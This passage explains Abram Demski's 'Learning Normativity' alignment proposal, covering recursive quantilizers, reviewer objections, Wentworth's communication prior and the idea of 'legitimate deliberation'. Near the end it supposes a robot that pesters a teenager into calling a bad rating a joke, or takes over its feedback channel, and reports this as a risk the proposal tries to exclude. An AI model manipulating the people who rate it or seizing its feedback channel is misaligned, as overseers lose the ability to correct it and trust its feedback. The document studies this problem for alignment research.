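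Demski's first version, in *Learning Normativity*, turned each piece of feedback into a permanent update, so the joke would have counted as praise forever. Demski considered this its most significant problem.

Even in the second version, a system that understands the joke loses marks in the first round for disagreeing with the rating. One joke among thousands of ratings shouldn't matter much, especially since the quantilizer keeps a whole top fraction of the systems. But if the teenager jokes constantly, the first round might select systems that take the jokes seriously.

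The ideal version also assumes that people give all their feedback before the first round. In practice, they would keep adding more, and a partly trained system might be too confident in its interpretation for the new feedback to change it. Demski suggests retraining from scratch on all the feedback, at least early on.

By the end of the second post, Demski doubted that quantilizers were the right starting point. If each round can multiply the risk of catastrophe by ten, four rounds can raise the upper limit on that risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1, which makes the limit useless. Later rounds might detect catastrophes better and so reduce the risk, but Demski had no argument that they would improve fast enough. One poor value function can also lead to the selection of worse ones.

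### Objections from reviewers

In June 2021, Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman reviewed *Learning Normativity* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. They objected that language has no single correct usage for a learner to approach. For example, journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and good grammar doesn't make writing compelling. This is more of a problem for Demski's example than for the proposal, since a robot could learn different norms for different occasions. They also pointed out that Demski hadn't defined "feedback" or "process" and hadn't argued that the demands were essential for safety.

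The reviewers' criticism of the regress is more serious. Demski suggests learning a mapping from what people say to what they mean, but the feedback that teaches the mapping can't be fully trusted either, so the reviewers think this only restates the problem. Merging all the levels into one learner would require a way to correct how it applies its shared principles, and would fail if each higher level kept adding important information. A learner that accepts feedback about itself would depend heavily on its initial assumptions. The reviewers added that a research agenda doesn't have to solve the problems it raises.

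The dependence on initial assumptions seems hard to avoid. A robot that starts out convinced the family is always joking could take "no, we're serious" as another joke.

### Assuming that people are trying to communicate

In the comments on *Learning Normativity*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposed starting from the assumption that the person is trying to tell the learner something. Wentworth's *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020) works out a simple version. Suppose the parent wants a red cup, a red plate or a blue plate, and can use only three phrases:

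| Phrase | Literal reading | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The red one" | Red cup or red plate | Red cup or red plate | Red cup |
| "The plate" | Red plate or blue plate | Red plate | Red plate |
| "The blue one" | Blue plate | Blue plate | Blue plate |

A parent who wanted the blue plate would have said "the blue one", so "the plate" must mean the red plate. That gives the red plate a clear phrase of its own, so "the red one" must mean the cup. In general, the learner looks for probabilities that satisfy

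P(meaning | message) ∝ P₀(meaning | message) × P(message is the best choice | meaning)

where P₀ is the literal reading and the best choice is the message that gives the intended meaning the highest probability. Many private codes satisfy this formula. Wentworth selects one by starting from the literal reading and updating repeatedly, as in the table.

People don't think through this many steps, so a practical version needs a model of how they really choose their words. An error in that model could mislead the robot, as with the pedagogic reading. Wentworth hopes a roughly correct model would be enough. The robot could treat the model, and even its own program code, as messages from designers who meant something slightly different, and correct small errors in both.

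Demski agreed that a learner needs to see feedback as an attempt to communicate, but objected that building in one model of communication could permanently limit the learner to that model. For example, the robot would take "the five stars were a joke" as a request to disregard the rating. That would be correct if the teenager meant it, but wrong if she said it to hide her embarrassment, and the robot might have no way to revise the assumption that misled it. Wentworth largely accepted the objection, and wrote that the idea solves "basically none of the core problems of alignment".

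### Which future corrections to trust

Demski's sequence *Pointing at Normativity* develops the idea in later posts. One of them, *Complete Feedback*, proposes that trainers should be able to correct any part of a system's reasoning, instead of only rewarding what it does. Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* explains why the system must also judge which corrections to trust.

Suppose the robot trusts all its future beliefs. If it expects the teenager to admit tomorrow that tonight's five stars are a joke, it can ignore them tonight. If it expects people to conclude on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it will shut down on Tuesday. But the robot can also abuse this trust. After getting one star for breaking a jug, it could pester the teenager until she says the star was a joke, and then believe her.

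Demski's remedy is for the robot to trust future feedback only if it is legitimate, which excludes feedback the robot gets by manipulating people or taking over the feedback channel. Demski expects legitimacy to have no simple definition, and acknowledges that a definition that misses some kinds of manipulation could be catastrophic. One commenter objected that people's ideas of legitimacy conflict, so learners that start from slightly different ideas of legitimacy could reach incompatible conclusions.

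No one seems to have tested Demski's proposal. The posts report no experiments and no working recursive quantilizer, and they don't prove that errors would shrink from one round to the next. As a small first test of reinterpretation, researchers could train a learner on ratings that include some jokes, tell it afterwards that a few of them were jokes, and check whether it also reconsiders similar ratings that nobody mentioned.
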